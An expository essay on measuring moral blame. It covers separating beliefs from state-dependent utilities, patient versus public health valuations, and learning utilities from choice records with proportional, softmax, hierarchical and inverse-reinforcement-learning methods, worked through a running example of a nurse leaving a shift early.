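The question about the coin works because the parent knows the odds. When people bet on real events, they use their own probabilities, and the economist Jacques Drèze points out that these appear in expected utility only multiplied by utilities. So someone who bets little on an event may think it unlikely, or may expect the winnings to mean little to her if it happens.

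*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He thinks the chances are even. Money would be worth half as much to him if she died, so a bet that pays a pound if she survives is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to him, and a bet that pays a pound if she dies is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. He will therefore bet like a man who values money equally either way and thinks she has a 2/3 chance of surviving. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he will bet as if he were certain she would live. This matters if she is relying on his bets to decide whether to have the operation.

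There is always another explanation of this kind. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the general rule. The probabilities can be replaced with any others, as long as none is zero, if the utilities in each state are multiplied by the old probability divided by the new one. Each product of probability and utility then stays the same, and so does every choice. According to Baccelli, the economist Edi Karni has often made the same observation.

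Here are two explanations of how the nurse might bet on an evening when she doesn't yet know whether her child will be hurt.

| | Child hurt | Child fine |
|---|---|---|
| First explanation: probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Value of being at home | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Value of patient unharmed | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second explanation: probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Value of being at home | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value of patient unharmed | 0.13 | 0.8 |

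With either explanation, probability times value is 0.12 and 0.08 for being at home, and 0.08 and 0.32 for the patient's safety. She makes the same choices in both cases. But if the child is hurt and the nurse leaves, her blame is 0.16 with the first set of values and 0.32 with the second.

One way to decide between them is to change the probabilities. Drèze imagines a sailor who may meet a storm on his way to the Azores. A volunteer crew would make him less likely to lose his mast, and tomorrow's forecast will change the probability of a storm. His choices with and without the crew, and after each possible forecast, provide information that a single set of bets doesn't.

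The nurse could similarly hire a more careful babysitter, who halves the chance of an injury. On the first explanation, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, and the products for being at home become 0.06 and 0.09. The second explanation, on which being at home is always worth 0.2, now fails because it would need probabilities of 0.3 and 0.45, which don't add up to 1. The only values that work with both babysitters are 0.6 and 0.1. To learn this, an observer has to compare the nurse's choices across the two babysitters on a single scale, for example by offering her lotteries over which babysitter and which bet she gets. The observer also has to assume that the choice of babysitter doesn't affect how much she wants to be at home. Drèze makes the same kind of assumption, and concedes that his full conditions will often fail.

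Tsakas has people bet on something else instead. In his example a man is paralysed, and his wife would value money more if he recovered and she could spend it with him. He is in a trial that gives him a 50% chance of getting the real drug. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had, so her bets on the treatment reveal her beliefs in the ordinary way. Suppose they show that she would put the probability that he got the drug at 2/3 if he recovered and 0.4 if he didn't. These average out to 50% only if she puts his overall probability of recovery at 0.375. She therefore gives him a 0.25 chance of recovering without the drug and a 0.5 chance with it.

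Another approach is to ask about choices that nobody could face. Schervish and colleagues use hypothetical acts that award both a prize and the state of the world in which the person receives it. Karni and Schmeidler, in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), add preferences over lotteries of this kind to ordinary preferences over acts. If the two sets of preferences agree within each state, the probabilities are unique even when the utilities depend on the state. The question about a coin that decides whether the child gets hurt is of this type. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. That seems to add little difficulty for a judge of blame, who is asking people questions anyway.

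A judge also has good reason to keep probabilities and utilities separate. Drèze mentions the common view that medical decisions should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities. A ward manager may likewise want to take the chance of a fall from the ward's records and the value of an evening at home from parents. The manager should state the odds in each question and check that the parents believe them. Otherwise, a parent who thinks "he probably won't fall" will seem to care less about the patient than she really does.

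### Patients and people who imagine being patients

There is good evidence from medicine that people in different situations value the same outcome differently. Boyd, Sutherland and colleagues (1990), in *Whose Utilities for Decision Analysis?*, asked five groups to value a description of life with a colostomy, using the standard gamble and two other methods. The groups were patients who had colostomies after surgery for rectal cancer, patients who had received radiotherapy for the same disease and had no colostomy, specialist doctors, and two groups of healthy people. The patients with colostomies and the doctors gave significantly higher values than the patients without colostomies. *Decision-making strategies* reports values of 0.92 for patients with colostomies and 0.80 for patients without, where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health.

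A gap of 0.12 can change a treatment decision. Suppose that 70% of patients survive after surgery with a colostomy and 60% after radiotherapy without one. If life with a colostomy is worth 0.80, surgery has an expected utility of 0.56 and radiotherapy has 0.60, so radiotherapy is better. If it is worth 0.92, the expected utility of surgery rises to 0.644 and surgery is better.

Not all studies find such a large gap. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) combined 30 studies that compared patients with other people. With the time trade-off, patients gave values 0.05 higher on average, but with the standard gamble there was no clear difference. The time trade-off gap was 0.24 when patients valued their own health and other people valued a description, but 0.02 when both groups valued a description. The larger figure comes from three estimates, and Peeters does not draw firm conclusions from it. Still,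 the difference between the two figures suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the two groups have different things in mind.

Some of the difference between patients' and the public's values remains when both groups value the same descriptions. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn’s disease*, about 200 patients and 221 members of the public used time trade-off to value descriptions of this bowel disease. For severe disease, the average was 0.73 among patients and 0.65 among the public. For mild disease, it was 0.87 among patients and 0.88 among the public.

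### A change of value or a mistake

One explanation is that healthy people fail to imagine how well they would adapt. *Ignorance of hedonic adaptation to hemodialysis* measured the moods of kidney patients in daily life and found that healthy people did not foresee the patients' adaptation. *Decision-making strategies* reports that the gap between the two groups' answers shrinks when researchers ask healthy people to think about how they might adapt, which suggests that at least part of the gap was a mistake.

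But adaptation is a real change, and it depends on the circumstances. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed colostomy patients for six months, starting a week after the operation. Patients with permanent colostomies adapted, while those who could hope for a reversal did not. A colostomy is apparently easier to live with when there is no prospect of reversing it, so its utility depends on the context unless we redescribe the outcome to include that prospect.

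This complicates an earlier result from *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006), a survey of 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had theirs reversed, and 567 members of the public. The former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than the current patients did, and about as much as the public did. The researchers suggest that the former patients misremembered. But their colostomies turned out to be reversible, so perhaps they never adapted and accurately remember that it was bad.

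A third possibility is that people use the scale differently. *It must be awful for them* found that raters' own health affected how far apart they placed conditions of different severity. But in both Germany and Spain, *To What Extent Do Patient Preferences Differ From General Population Preferences?* (Ludwig, Ramos-Goni and colleagues, 2021) found that patients gave more weight than the public to moving around, looking after themselves and doing their usual activities, and less to pain and anxiety. Scale use can't easily explain this, because stretching a scale would change every weight by the same factor. Patients also aren't always more positive. *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* (Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues, 2005) found that people with pain gave it lower utilities than people without it.

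Health agencies disagree about whom to ask. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* reports that the British and Dutch agencies use the public's values, while a Swedish one prefers patients'. *Whom should we ask?* reviews the arguments about which group is more accurate and finds that each side makes the same criticisms of the other's respondents, that they focus on the wrong things and judge from a distorted starting point.

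A judge of blame faces the same choice. Suppose parents who have never been at work while their child was hurt value being at home on such an evening at 0.3, and parents who have been through it value it at 0.6. The nurse's blame is 0.28 with the first figure and 0.16 with the second. The judge could describe such an evening in detail to the first group and ask again. If their answers rise to 0.6, they had failed to imagine it, and the judge should use 0.6. If they still say 0.3, the two groups probably disagree about what matters, and both figures may be reasonable. The experienced parents can be wrong too, because some of them will have left their own posts to go to their children, and a high value for being at home makes what they did look better.

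## Learning a utility function from choices

A ward manager could look through the ward's records instead of asking parents hypothetical questions. If the records list who left early, on which evenings, and what happened to the patients, the manager may be able to infer from nurses' choices how much they value being at home. Hammond and Belle's system can learn a utility function in this way.

### From records to weights

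The system first estimates the probabilities of contexts, decisions and outcomes from the data. It stores them in a *probabilistic sentential decision diagram*, a structure that makes probabilities quick to compute and assigns zero probability to any combination the user has ruled out, such as a nurse being at home and at work at once.

The system then needs an assumption that connects choices to utilities. Hammond and Belle assume that people choose a decision with a probability proportional to its expected utility:

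probability of a decision in context X = its expected utility in X / total expected utility of all the decisions available in X

An example in the journal version of their work, *Learning tractable probabilistic models for moral responsibility and blame* (Hammond and Belle, 2021), fits this rule. A man called Alfred can go back for his umbrella on the way to work, which makes him late half the time. Being on time is worth 2 to him and being dry is worth 3. If it is raining, going back has an expected utility of 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 and walking on has 2. If it isn't raining, going back still has 4 and walking on has 5. In Hammond and Belle's invented data, people fetch the umbrella with probability 0.667 when it rains and 0.444 when it doesn't, which match the 4/6 and 4/9 given by the rule. So when it rains, a third of these people knowingly get wet even though they would do better to go back.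 Hammond and Belle remark that people with Alfred's values who chose like this would be irrational.

As before, the nurse values the patient's safety at 0.4 and being at home at 0.1 on an ordinary evening or 0.6 when her child is hurt. On an ordinary evening, the expected utility is 0.30 for leaving and 0.36 for staying. When her child is hurt, it is 0.80 for leaving and still 0.36 for staying. The rule predicts that 0.30/0.66 = 45% of nurses leave on ordinary evenings and 0.80/1.16 = 69% leave when their child is hurt.

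Now imagine that the manager knows these percentages and the risk of a fall, but not the values. If the utility function is linear, each feature of the outcome has a weight, and the system looks for weights that make each decision's expected utility equal to its probability. When a child is hurt, the equations are:

- Leaving: 0.5 × (weight of patient unharmed) + (weight of at home) = 0.69
- Staying: 0.9 × (weight of patient unharmed) = 0.31

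Usually no set of weights fits every equation exactly, so the system uses regression to choose the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. This penalty, called L2 regularisation, discourages large weights that the data barely support. With no penalty, the weights here are 0.34 for the patient's safety and 0.52 for being at home, which gives the correct ratio of 1.5. With λ = 0.1, the weights shrink to 0.33 and 0.48, and the ratio falls to 1.43.

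The weights also can't be negative, so a user has to describe a bad outcome by its absence, as "patient unharmed" rather than "patient falls". The system also can't represent a nurse who *wants* the patient to fall.

Hammond and Belle call the proportionality assumption "relatively uncontroversial", since it amounts to saying that people are more likely to choose a decision with a higher expected utility. But many other rules have that property, and proportionality is a much stronger claim. If being at home were worth nothing, leaving would have an expected utility of 0.20 and staying 0.36. The rule would then predict that 36% of nurses abandon their patients for no benefit. On a real ward perhaps 5% of nurses leave early, and no non-negative weights can make the rule predict that.

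### One set of weights or one for each context

With n outcome features and k contexts, a fixed linear utility function has n weights, while a context-dependent one can have up to n × k. The difference is small for the nurse, with two weights versus four. But ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 contexts, so a context-dependent function with two features would need up to 2,048 weights. Most of those contexts would occur on only a few evenings, or never.

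The manager might therefore fit a fixed function to the choices from both kinds of evening together. If the two kinds are equally common, 57% of nurses leave overall. The function predicts 57% only if being at home is worth 0.70 times as much as the patient's safety, which is 0.28 when the patient's safety is worth 0.4. Leaving then has an expected utility of 0.48 and staying has 0.36, so the nurse's blame is 0.4 × (1 − 0.12), or about 0.35, on both evenings. The correct score for the nurse who just wants to be at home is 0.40, so the fixed function gives her an excuse she doesn't deserve. The correct score for the nurse whose child is hurt is 0.224, so she loses most of her excuse.

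The fixed function's error depends on how the manager pools the data. If a child is hurt on only one evening in ten, 48% of nurses leave overall, which makes being at home worth 0.13 and gives everybody a score of 0.40. The published regression would still put the value at 0.28, because it has one equation for each decision in each context, however rare the context is, and so gives ordinary evenings and emergencies equal weight.

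The manager can at least see when a fixed function fails. It predicts that 57% of nurses leave on both kinds of evening, but 45% left on one kind and 69% on the other. A difference in leaving rates doesn't always mean that values changed. When a second nurse is sitting near the patient, leaving has an expected utility of 0.42 even with fixed values, so the rule predicts that 54% leave. But here the danger to the patient is the same on both kinds of evening, so the manager has good evidence that the function is missing something.

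Fitting each context separately removes this warning sign. With two weights per context, the manager can match any percentage of 36% or more, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the weights are right. The manager would have to test the weights on choices that weren't used to fit them, preferably from evenings when the danger was different.

### Putting both evenings on one scale

Separate fits have a more serious problem, which remains even with unlimited data. If we halve every utility on the evening when the child is hurt, the patient's safety is worth 0.2 and being at home 0.3. Leaving then has an expected utility of 0.40 and staying has 0.18. The proportional rule still predicts that 69% of nurses leave, because both the numerator and the denominator have halved. But the expected utility lost by staying falls from 0.44 to 0.22, and the nurse's blame rises from 0.224 to 0.312. Because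 both sets of utilities predict the same choices, data on what nurses did on such evenings can't determine which blame score is right.

Adding a constant to the utilities changes the prediction. If every utility on that evening were higher by 1, the rule would predict that 57% leave instead of 69%. The proportional rule requires a real zero point, and the blame formula requires a common scale. Hammond and Belle point out that rescaling or adding a constant doesn't affect their kind of utilities, but this is true only for comparing acts.

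The published regression fixes the scale implicitly by setting expected utilities equal to probabilities. This makes them add up to 1 in every context, though the true totals are 0.66 on ordinary evenings and 1.16 when the child is hurt. These nurses valued the patient's safety equally on both evenings, but the regression therefore puts its value at 0.61 on ordinary evenings and 0.34 when the child is hurt. A manager might wrongly conclude that nurses care less about patients when their own children are injured. The scale also depends on the number of options. If nurses with a hurt child could arrange cover before leaving, and this lowered the chance of a fall to 0.2, three expected utilities would have to add up to 1, and being at home would get a weight of 0.29 instead of 0.52.

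We can solve this by holding one weight equal across contexts. A fall hurts the patient just as much whatever has happened to the nurse's child, so it is reasonable to fix the value of his safety at 0.4 on both evenings. When the child is hurt, 69% leave and 31% stay, so leaving must have 2.22 times the expected utility of staying. Staying has an expected utility of 0.36, so leaving has 0.80, and being at home must be worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The same calculation for the ordinary evening gives 0.10. These are the true values, so the blame scores are also correct.

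This works only if the weight the manager holds fixed really is the same on both evenings. If the manager instead fixes the value of being at home at 0.1, the patient's safety must be worth 0.067 when the child is hurt, and the nurse's blame is 0.37. The choices fit both sets of values equally well. To decide between them, the manager needs either a moral reason for holding one value constant or an answer to a question that covers both evenings, like the one about the coin that decides whether the child gets hurt.

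Redescribing the outcome also puts the evenings on one scale. A fixed function with weights for "patient unharmed", "at home" and "child comforted" has only three weights, and it uses the first two on both evenings. The values 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 predict 45% and 69% exactly. But the published regression wouldn't find them, because it still tries to make the expected utilities add up to 1. If we rescale its answer so that the patient's safety is worth 0.4, being at home is worth 0.18 and comforting the child 0.20, which makes the nurse's blame 0.31 when her child is hurt. A better equation for each context is

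(share who stay) × EU(leaving) = (share who leave) × EU(staying)

which holds whatever the total is. One overall scale remains free, and the judge can fix it by setting one weight.

### Choosing with noise

The most common alternative to the proportional rule is the *softmax* rule:

probability of an act = exp(EU(act)/τ) / sum over all available acts of exp(EU/τ)

Here τ measures how noisy the choices are. If τ is close to zero, people nearly always choose the act with the higher expected utility, and if it is very large, they choose almost at random. Hammond and Belle also allow the probability of a decision to be proportional to some function f of its expected utility, and mention f(x) = exp(x) − 1 as a slightly modified form of softmax.

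Under softmax, only the differences between expected utilities matter. Add 10 to every utility on one evening, and each exponential is multiplied by the same number, which cancels. Cost is a difference too, so the added constant doesn't affect blame. When there are two options, we can turn the rule round:

extra cost of staying = τ × ln(share who leave / share who stay)

The manager can calculate this cost from the percentages alone if τ is known and is the same every evening. But choices don't reveal τ. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour and note that the scale of the rewards and the amount of noise can't be identified separately. They follow the usual practice of setting τ to 1 and measuring rewards in those units. This is fine for many purposes,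 but the blame formula compares cost with N, so the choice of unit affects the result. Here is what the same figure of 69% implies when N is 1.

| Assumed choice rule | Extra cost of staying | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, patient's safety worth 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.224 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.336 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The highest score is more than four times the lowest, although nothing about the nurses has changed. Hammond and Belle also found that the sizes of the utilities they learned depended greatly on f.

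The noise may also differ between evenings. A parent who has just heard that her child is hurt may choose more erratically than usual. If τ is 0.2 on ordinary evenings but 0.4 in an emergency, the extra disutility of staying is 0.32 instead of 0.16, and the nurse's blame is 0.27. So softmax avoids the problem of scale only if the noise is known and constant.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithm of each act's probability can stand in for its reward when comparing ways of behaving. In the nurse's case, leaving would get ln 0.69 = −0.37 and staying would get ln 0.31 = −1.17, a difference of 0.80. A judge who counts all outcomes and accepts τ = 1 needs nothing else. But these two numbers don't separate the value of being at home from the value of the patient's safety. A judge who wants only the burden on the nurse has to separate them, perhaps by comparing similar evenings with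 and without a second nurse near the bed. The difference between the two kinds of evening would measure how much the danger to the patient matters, still in units of noise.

They mainly study sequences of decisions, in which an act can change the next situation. Adding a constant to one situation's rewards can now affect what someone chooses. If the nurse can choose a babysitter who makes an injury less likely, her choice depends on how bad an evening with an injury would be for her overall. Drèze uses the same kind of evidence to separate probabilities from values.

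A more basic limitation of both choice rules is that they turn common behaviour into an excuse. If 69% of nurses leave on the night of the cup final, and the danger is the same, the manager will learn the same values as for the evening when a child is hurt and will give the same low score. Hammond and Belle warn that such data may contain biases we would consider unethical. A judge can still use the records, but must first decide which circumstances may have their own weights, for example by including a hurt child but not a football match.

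### Borrowing information from other people and other contexts

When the records cover only a few evenings in each context, *hierarchical* models seem a good compromise between one pooled fit and many separate fits. They assume that individuals have different weights but belong to a group with a shared average, so what we learn about one member helps us estimate the weights of the others.

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, propose that people learn morality in roughly this way, by inferring from others' actions and judgments how much weight they give to the welfare of different people, such as their relatives. The theory also includes "meta-values", which lead a learner to adjust her own weights so that they are closer to other people's and consistent with her own attachments.

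*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. Visitors typically see 13 dilemmas and choose whether the car swerves in each. Kim and colleagues describe an outcome by counting who is saved, such as the number of old men, doctors, or pedestrians crossing on a red light. They convert these counts into 18 features that are more abstract, such as being old or female, and the utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of these features. A two-option softmax then gives the probability of swerving.

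Kim and colleagues keep the utility function fixed by including crossing on red, which is a circumstance, in the description of the outcome. The function is additive, with separate weights for age and crossing on red, so having crossed on red changes the value of saving a child and the value of saving an adult by the same amount. The function would need an extra feature to represent a respondent who blames jaywalking adults but not jaywalking children.

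The model draws each person's weights from a normal distribution centred on the group's average, and it also learns which weights tend to go together. For example, someone who places a high value on saving babies probably places a high value on saving pregnant women. To test the model, Kim and colleagues drew groups of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 respondents who had each made 13 judgments. They fitted the model to each person's first eight judgments and predicted the remaining five. Its accuracy rose as the groups grew. A version that treated each person as unrelated to the others didn't improve, because it couldn't use other people's judgments to estimate a person's weights.

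Kim and colleagues also looked at how long 1,727 American respondents took to make 22,451 judgments. People were slower when the model's predicted chance of swerving was near one half. A quick answer may therefore indicate a large difference in utility, and they suggest using response times to learn weights faster. Response times might also help with the problem of noise, since a percentage alone can't distinguish a large difference from a small one that people notice reliably.

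Kim and colleagues share information between people, but the same mathematics could apply to contexts. Suppose the value of being at home averages 0.2 across all kinds of evening, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A few nurses have left when their children were hurt, and the value estimated from their choices is 0.6, with a standard error of 0.2. A hierarchical model gives the average and the new estimate equal weight, so the value becomes 0.4 and the nurse's blame is 0.30. If more data reduced the standard error to 0.05, the value would be 0.58 and her blame 0.23.

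This is sensible statistics, but it causes a problem when judging blame. The nurse gets a higher score simply because few nurses have been in her position, and the circumstances that excuse people most tend to be rare. A judge can reduce the problem by averaging emergencies separately, so that the estimate for an evening with a hurt child draws on an evening with a house fire rather than on an ordinary evening.

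A system can also learn which contexts belong together. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked 101 people to respond to acts in short scenarios with "blame", "neutral" or "support". The 300 scenarios covered six kinds of act, such as stealing or performing euthanasia, with 50 scenarios for each. For each kind of act, their system groups scenarios that received similar responses and treats each group as a moral context. It creates a new group when a scenario's responses differ too much from those in every existing group, and it merges groups that become too similar. A language model then lists features of the scenarios, and the system learns which features predict a scenario's group.

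On average, the system's prediction matched the majority's response about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when the same language models answered directly. These were fairly small open models, the largest with 80 billion parameters, so the 30% figure is weak evidence of how the best current models would do. The extracted features are also not always reliable. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night, and the listed features include "armed attacker", although the sentence does not describe the stranger as armed.

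Morlat and colleagues learn from judgments of blame rather than from choices, so their groups are unsuitable as a source of utilities for a blame score. If a judge puts two evenings in different contexts because people blame the nurse less on one of them, and then gives "at home" a higher value in that evening's context, the score will only reproduce the blame judgment used to set that value. The groups are more useful for finding circumstances the judge hadn't thought of and for checking scores that came from elsewhere.

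### Letting context change how much a feature matters

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) separates what a person cares about from how much each feature matters in the circumstances. In the paper's example, a robot arm in a kitchen can pass straight over a stove that is off but should keep its distance from a hot one. The owner's preference for safety over speed is the same in both cases, but distance from the stove matters more to safety when the stove is hot.

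They represent this with *calibrated features*. A base feature, such as distance from the stove, goes into a learned function along with the full state of the kitchen, and the function returns an adjusted value. If the stove is off, every distance should get the same adjusted value. The reward is then a weighted sum of the adjusted features, with the same weights in every context. For the nurse, one could write

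U = 0.4 × (patient unharmed) + 0.6 × m(X) × (at home)

where m(X) is 1 when her child is hurt and 1/6 on an ordinary evening. This is still a context-dependent function of whether the patient is unharmed and whether she is at home. But the context can now affect only one feature, and in a way that the judge can inspect.

To learn the adjustment, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues show a person two states and ask whether the robot respects one particular feature better in the first, better in the second, or equally in both. For example, the mug near a laptop might be empty in one state and full in the other. Each question can therefore compare two contexts, which the nurses' choices on a single kind of evening can't do. To help put both kinds of evening on one scale, a judge could ask parents whether a nurse gains more by being at home on an ordinary evening or when her child is hurt, without mentioning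 the patient.

Their first experiments used simulated people and a simulated robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. Each task had three features, whose importance could depend on two circumstances, such as the heat of the stove and the fullness of the cup. The researchers compared their method, calibrated features, with one that learns a shared representation from several training tasks without separating context from preference. Both methods began with the same number of training questions, 100 when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. The researchers then taught each method ten new sets of preferences and counted how often it ranked pairs of states correctly. With only five to ten questions about the new preferences, calibrated features did up to 15% better. Not counting the initial training, they needed a tenth as many questions to reach the same accuracy.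 The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features.

The setup of these experiments favoured the method in some ways. The simulated people's rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form the method assumes, and when context affected only one feature, the researchers told the method which one it was. Even so, the method sometimes failed to learn that a feature doesn't matter at all in some contexts, as when the feature is distance from a stove and the stove is off.

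In a study, 12 people aged 22 to 65 each answered 100 questions about how a utensil's distance from a human should depend on the circumstances, and another 100 about its distance from the stove. They then rated four unlabelled versions of each feature, one uncalibrated and the others calibrated on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers. They rated every calibrated version significantly higher than the uncalibrated one, and the version with 50 answers higher than the one with 25. Ratings levelled off after 50 answers. So people can answer this kind of question, and 50 answers seem to be about enough for a simple feature. The study didn't test whether the calibrated features led to better rewards for the participants.

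The participants also disagreed about how context should matter. For the distance from a human, six of the 12 wanted roughly the same pattern, and the other six wanted five different variations. For the distance from the stove, seven agreed and each of the other five wanted something different. A judge who asks parents how much a child's injury matters should expect similar disagreement. Reporting the range of blame scores that the answers imply would be better than averaging the answers, which would hide the disagreement.

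Multiplying a feature isn't always the right way to represent a circumstance. Some parents place almost no value on an ordinary evening at home, say 0.01, but would very much want to be with a hurt child. If m(X) were six times as large in an emergency for everybody, being at home would still be worth only 0.06 to them. Comforting the child has its own value to these parents, so a separate feature, "child comforted", represents it better than a multiplier on the pleasure of being at home. The multiplier suits the kitchen example because heat is the only reason the distance from the stove matters.

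### Circumstances that nobody recorded

All of these methods assume that the records contain the circumstances that mattered. The ward's records may well not mention nurses' children. A user who asks for a context-dependent function can then still get the wrong answer, because X doesn't include the injury. The manager sees that 57% of nurses leave and learns that being at home is worth 0.28, just as with a fixed function. The manager also can't see that the function fits badly, because they can't split the evenings into two groups.

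*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in medical data. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In the paper's example, doctors always give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the data leave out blood pressure, a standard method may infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time, even though every patient got the right treatment.

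Benac and colleagues first find the single set of rewards that best explains the recorded data. They then hold those rewards fixed and, for each patient's whole course of treatment, look for the smallest adjustment that makes the doctors' actions look nearly optimal. The size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing. They had to restrict how the adjustments enter the reward, because if a hidden factor z contributes φ × z, one can shrink z and increase φ without changing the product, and the size of z then means nothing. This closely resembles the scale problem in the nurse's case.

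In simulated navigation tasks, where the researchers knew what they had hidden, the average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined one turn, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined two turns. In a cancer simulator, the adjustments grew from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition. In real records of intensive care patients with low blood pressure, standard rewards predicted 63% of the treatments and adjusted rewards predicted 89%, using 14 clinical variables and the time. When the researchers hid everything except the time, the average adjustment rose from 5.63 to 13.66. Adding back variables that predicted little hardly changed that average.

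The method fits each adjustment to the same actions it is supposed to explain, and a large enough adjustment could reproduce any sequence of actions. The jump from 63% to 89% therefore doesn't prove that the records lacked a quarter of the relevant facts. Benac and colleagues say that they measure how much information could be missing if the doctors acted nearly optimally, and that they can't recover what that information was.

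That condition makes the method risky for judging blame. It may be reasonable to presume that specialists had good reasons for their treatments, but a manager who presumes the same of every nurse who left has already excused them all. If the manager instead presumes that the records are complete, he can't distinguish the nurse whose child was hurt from the one who wanted to watch television.

A missing circumstance can distort the estimated danger as well as the estimated values. Hammond and Belle give the example of Alfred seeing his bus through the window. Seeing the bus affects both whether he goes back for his umbrella and whether he is late, so data that omit it give the wrong probability that fetching the umbrella will *make* him late. The error can be large on a ward where nurses leave mostly when their patients are asleep. Suppose that patients are asleep on half of all evenings and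 then fall with probability 0.1 whether or not the nurse is there. When patients are awake, they fall with probability 0.5 if the nurse leaves and 0.1 if the nurse stays. If nurses leave early on 80% of the evenings when patients are asleep and 20% of the evenings when they are awake, a fall follows 18% of early departures. A manager who can't tell which patients were asleep will put δ at 0.08, although it should be 0.4 for a nurse who left a patient who was awake.

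More data of the same kind won't fix either error. But a ward manager can ask the nurse why she left and then check whether her answer is true, which is usually impossible with old hospital records.

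## Three experiments with learned utilities and blame scores

Hammond and Belle tested their system on synthetic records of lung cancer patients, on players' choices in a management game, and on a survey about trolley problems. In each case they checked whether it had learned the right probabilities and utilities, and whether its blame scores were reasonable.

| | Lung cancer | Management game | Trolley survey |
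|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 100,000, all synthetic | 7,446 | 360 |
| Contexts | Spread of the cancer, test results | Six levels of the game | 30 arrangements of people on the tracks |
| Learned utility function | Apparently context-dependent | Context-dependent | Fixed |
| Standard for checking it | Life expectancy | Players' ratings and happiness | Survival rates |

The system mostly learned probabilities well, partly because users can rule out impossible combinations of variables. The trolley survey's 23 yes-or-no variables have more than eight million combinations, but only 180 are possible. The learned utilities were harder to check than the probabilities.

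### Lung cancer

The synthetic doctors mostly follow a strategy from a 1997 paper by Nease and Owens. They first decide whether to order a CT scan to see if the cancer has spread to the middle of the chest. They then decide whether to perform a mediastinoscopy, which gives fewer false alarms than the scan but carries a small risk of killing the patient. If the cancer hasn't spread there, the usual treatment is an operation to open the chest. If it has, the operation wouldn't lengthen the patient's life, so they use radiation, which is safer.

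The learned utility was 1.000 when the operation succeeded on a patient whose cancer hadn't spread, and it averaged 0.134 when a patient died. Hammond and Belle probably used a context-dependent utility function, though they don't state which kind they used. The spread of the cancer is part of the context in their model, and a fixed function couldn't give a successful operation different values depending on whether the cancer had spread.

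The order of these utilities is right, but their sizes are doubtful. On a scale of life expectancy, death should be worth 0, not 0.134. A more general problem is that the experimenters chose the high probability with which the synthetic doctors follow the recommended strategy. If 90% of the doctors order a scan, the proportional rule makes ordering it nine times as good as not ordering it, whether the scan adds a week or a year to the patient's life. Hammond and Belle accept that they can expect only the order to be right, but blame also depends on the sizes, because the mitigation factor depends on how large the cost is.

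They report two checks on the blame scores. In the first, a doctor who doesn't perform a mediastinoscopy gets a score of 0 for a death during diagnosis, as he should, since the procedure can only make such a death more likely. In the second, the cancer hasn't spread and the doctor performs only one test, so a false alarm would lead to the wrong treatment. The score is 0.013 for choosing the scan and 0.000 for choosing the mediastinoscopy, which fits the scan's higher rate of false alarms.

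A context has to be fixed before the act, but some of the contexts in this experiment depend on what the doctor does. In the 2018 version, Hammond and Belle list "no CT" as part of the context, though the doctor decides whether there is a scan. The journal version moves "no CT" to the outcomes and renames a positive result "CT would be positive". The model's rules still allow this to be true only if the doctor orders the scan, even though the new name suggests a fact about the patient that holds whether or not anyone scans him.

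The same mistake in the nurse's case would be to make "a colleague would answer the phone" true only on evenings when the nurse phones. Nobody could then calculate what would have happened if she had phoned on the other evenings. For the doctor who orders a scan, the blame formula uses the probability of each outcome without a scan, averaged over all contexts. Some of those contexts include "CT would be positive", which can't be true without a scan, so the probability is undefined there. Both sets of contexts give the same utilities and blame scores, and it is unclear which set produced them.

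### The management game

The second dataset comes from a game in which more than 1,000 people assigned tasks to virtual workers. After each level, players received ratings from 1 to 5 for timeliness and for quality, reported how happy they were with the result, and ticked boxes to describe their strategy. The five boxes covered strategies such as giving tasks to the most skilled workers or sharing the work evenly, so a player could report any of 32 combinations.

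If the proportional rule were right and happiness measured utility, players should choose a strategy more often when it makes them happier on average. Hammond and Belle found no obvious correlation. They suggest that players may have played too few rounds to learn which strategies worked, described their strategies inaccurately, or had little influence on the result. They still find the rule plausible. Their conclusion that the evidence isn't enough to refute it is fair, but the data don't support it either.

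The system then learned a linear, context-dependent utility function with a weight for each of the ten possible ratings on each of the six levels, for a total of 60 weights instead of the ten in a fixed function. Higher ratings should have higher weights. On average they did for timeliness, but the top rating for quality had only the third-highest weight. The weights also followed almost the same pattern as the frequencies of the ratings, with larger weights for more common ratings.

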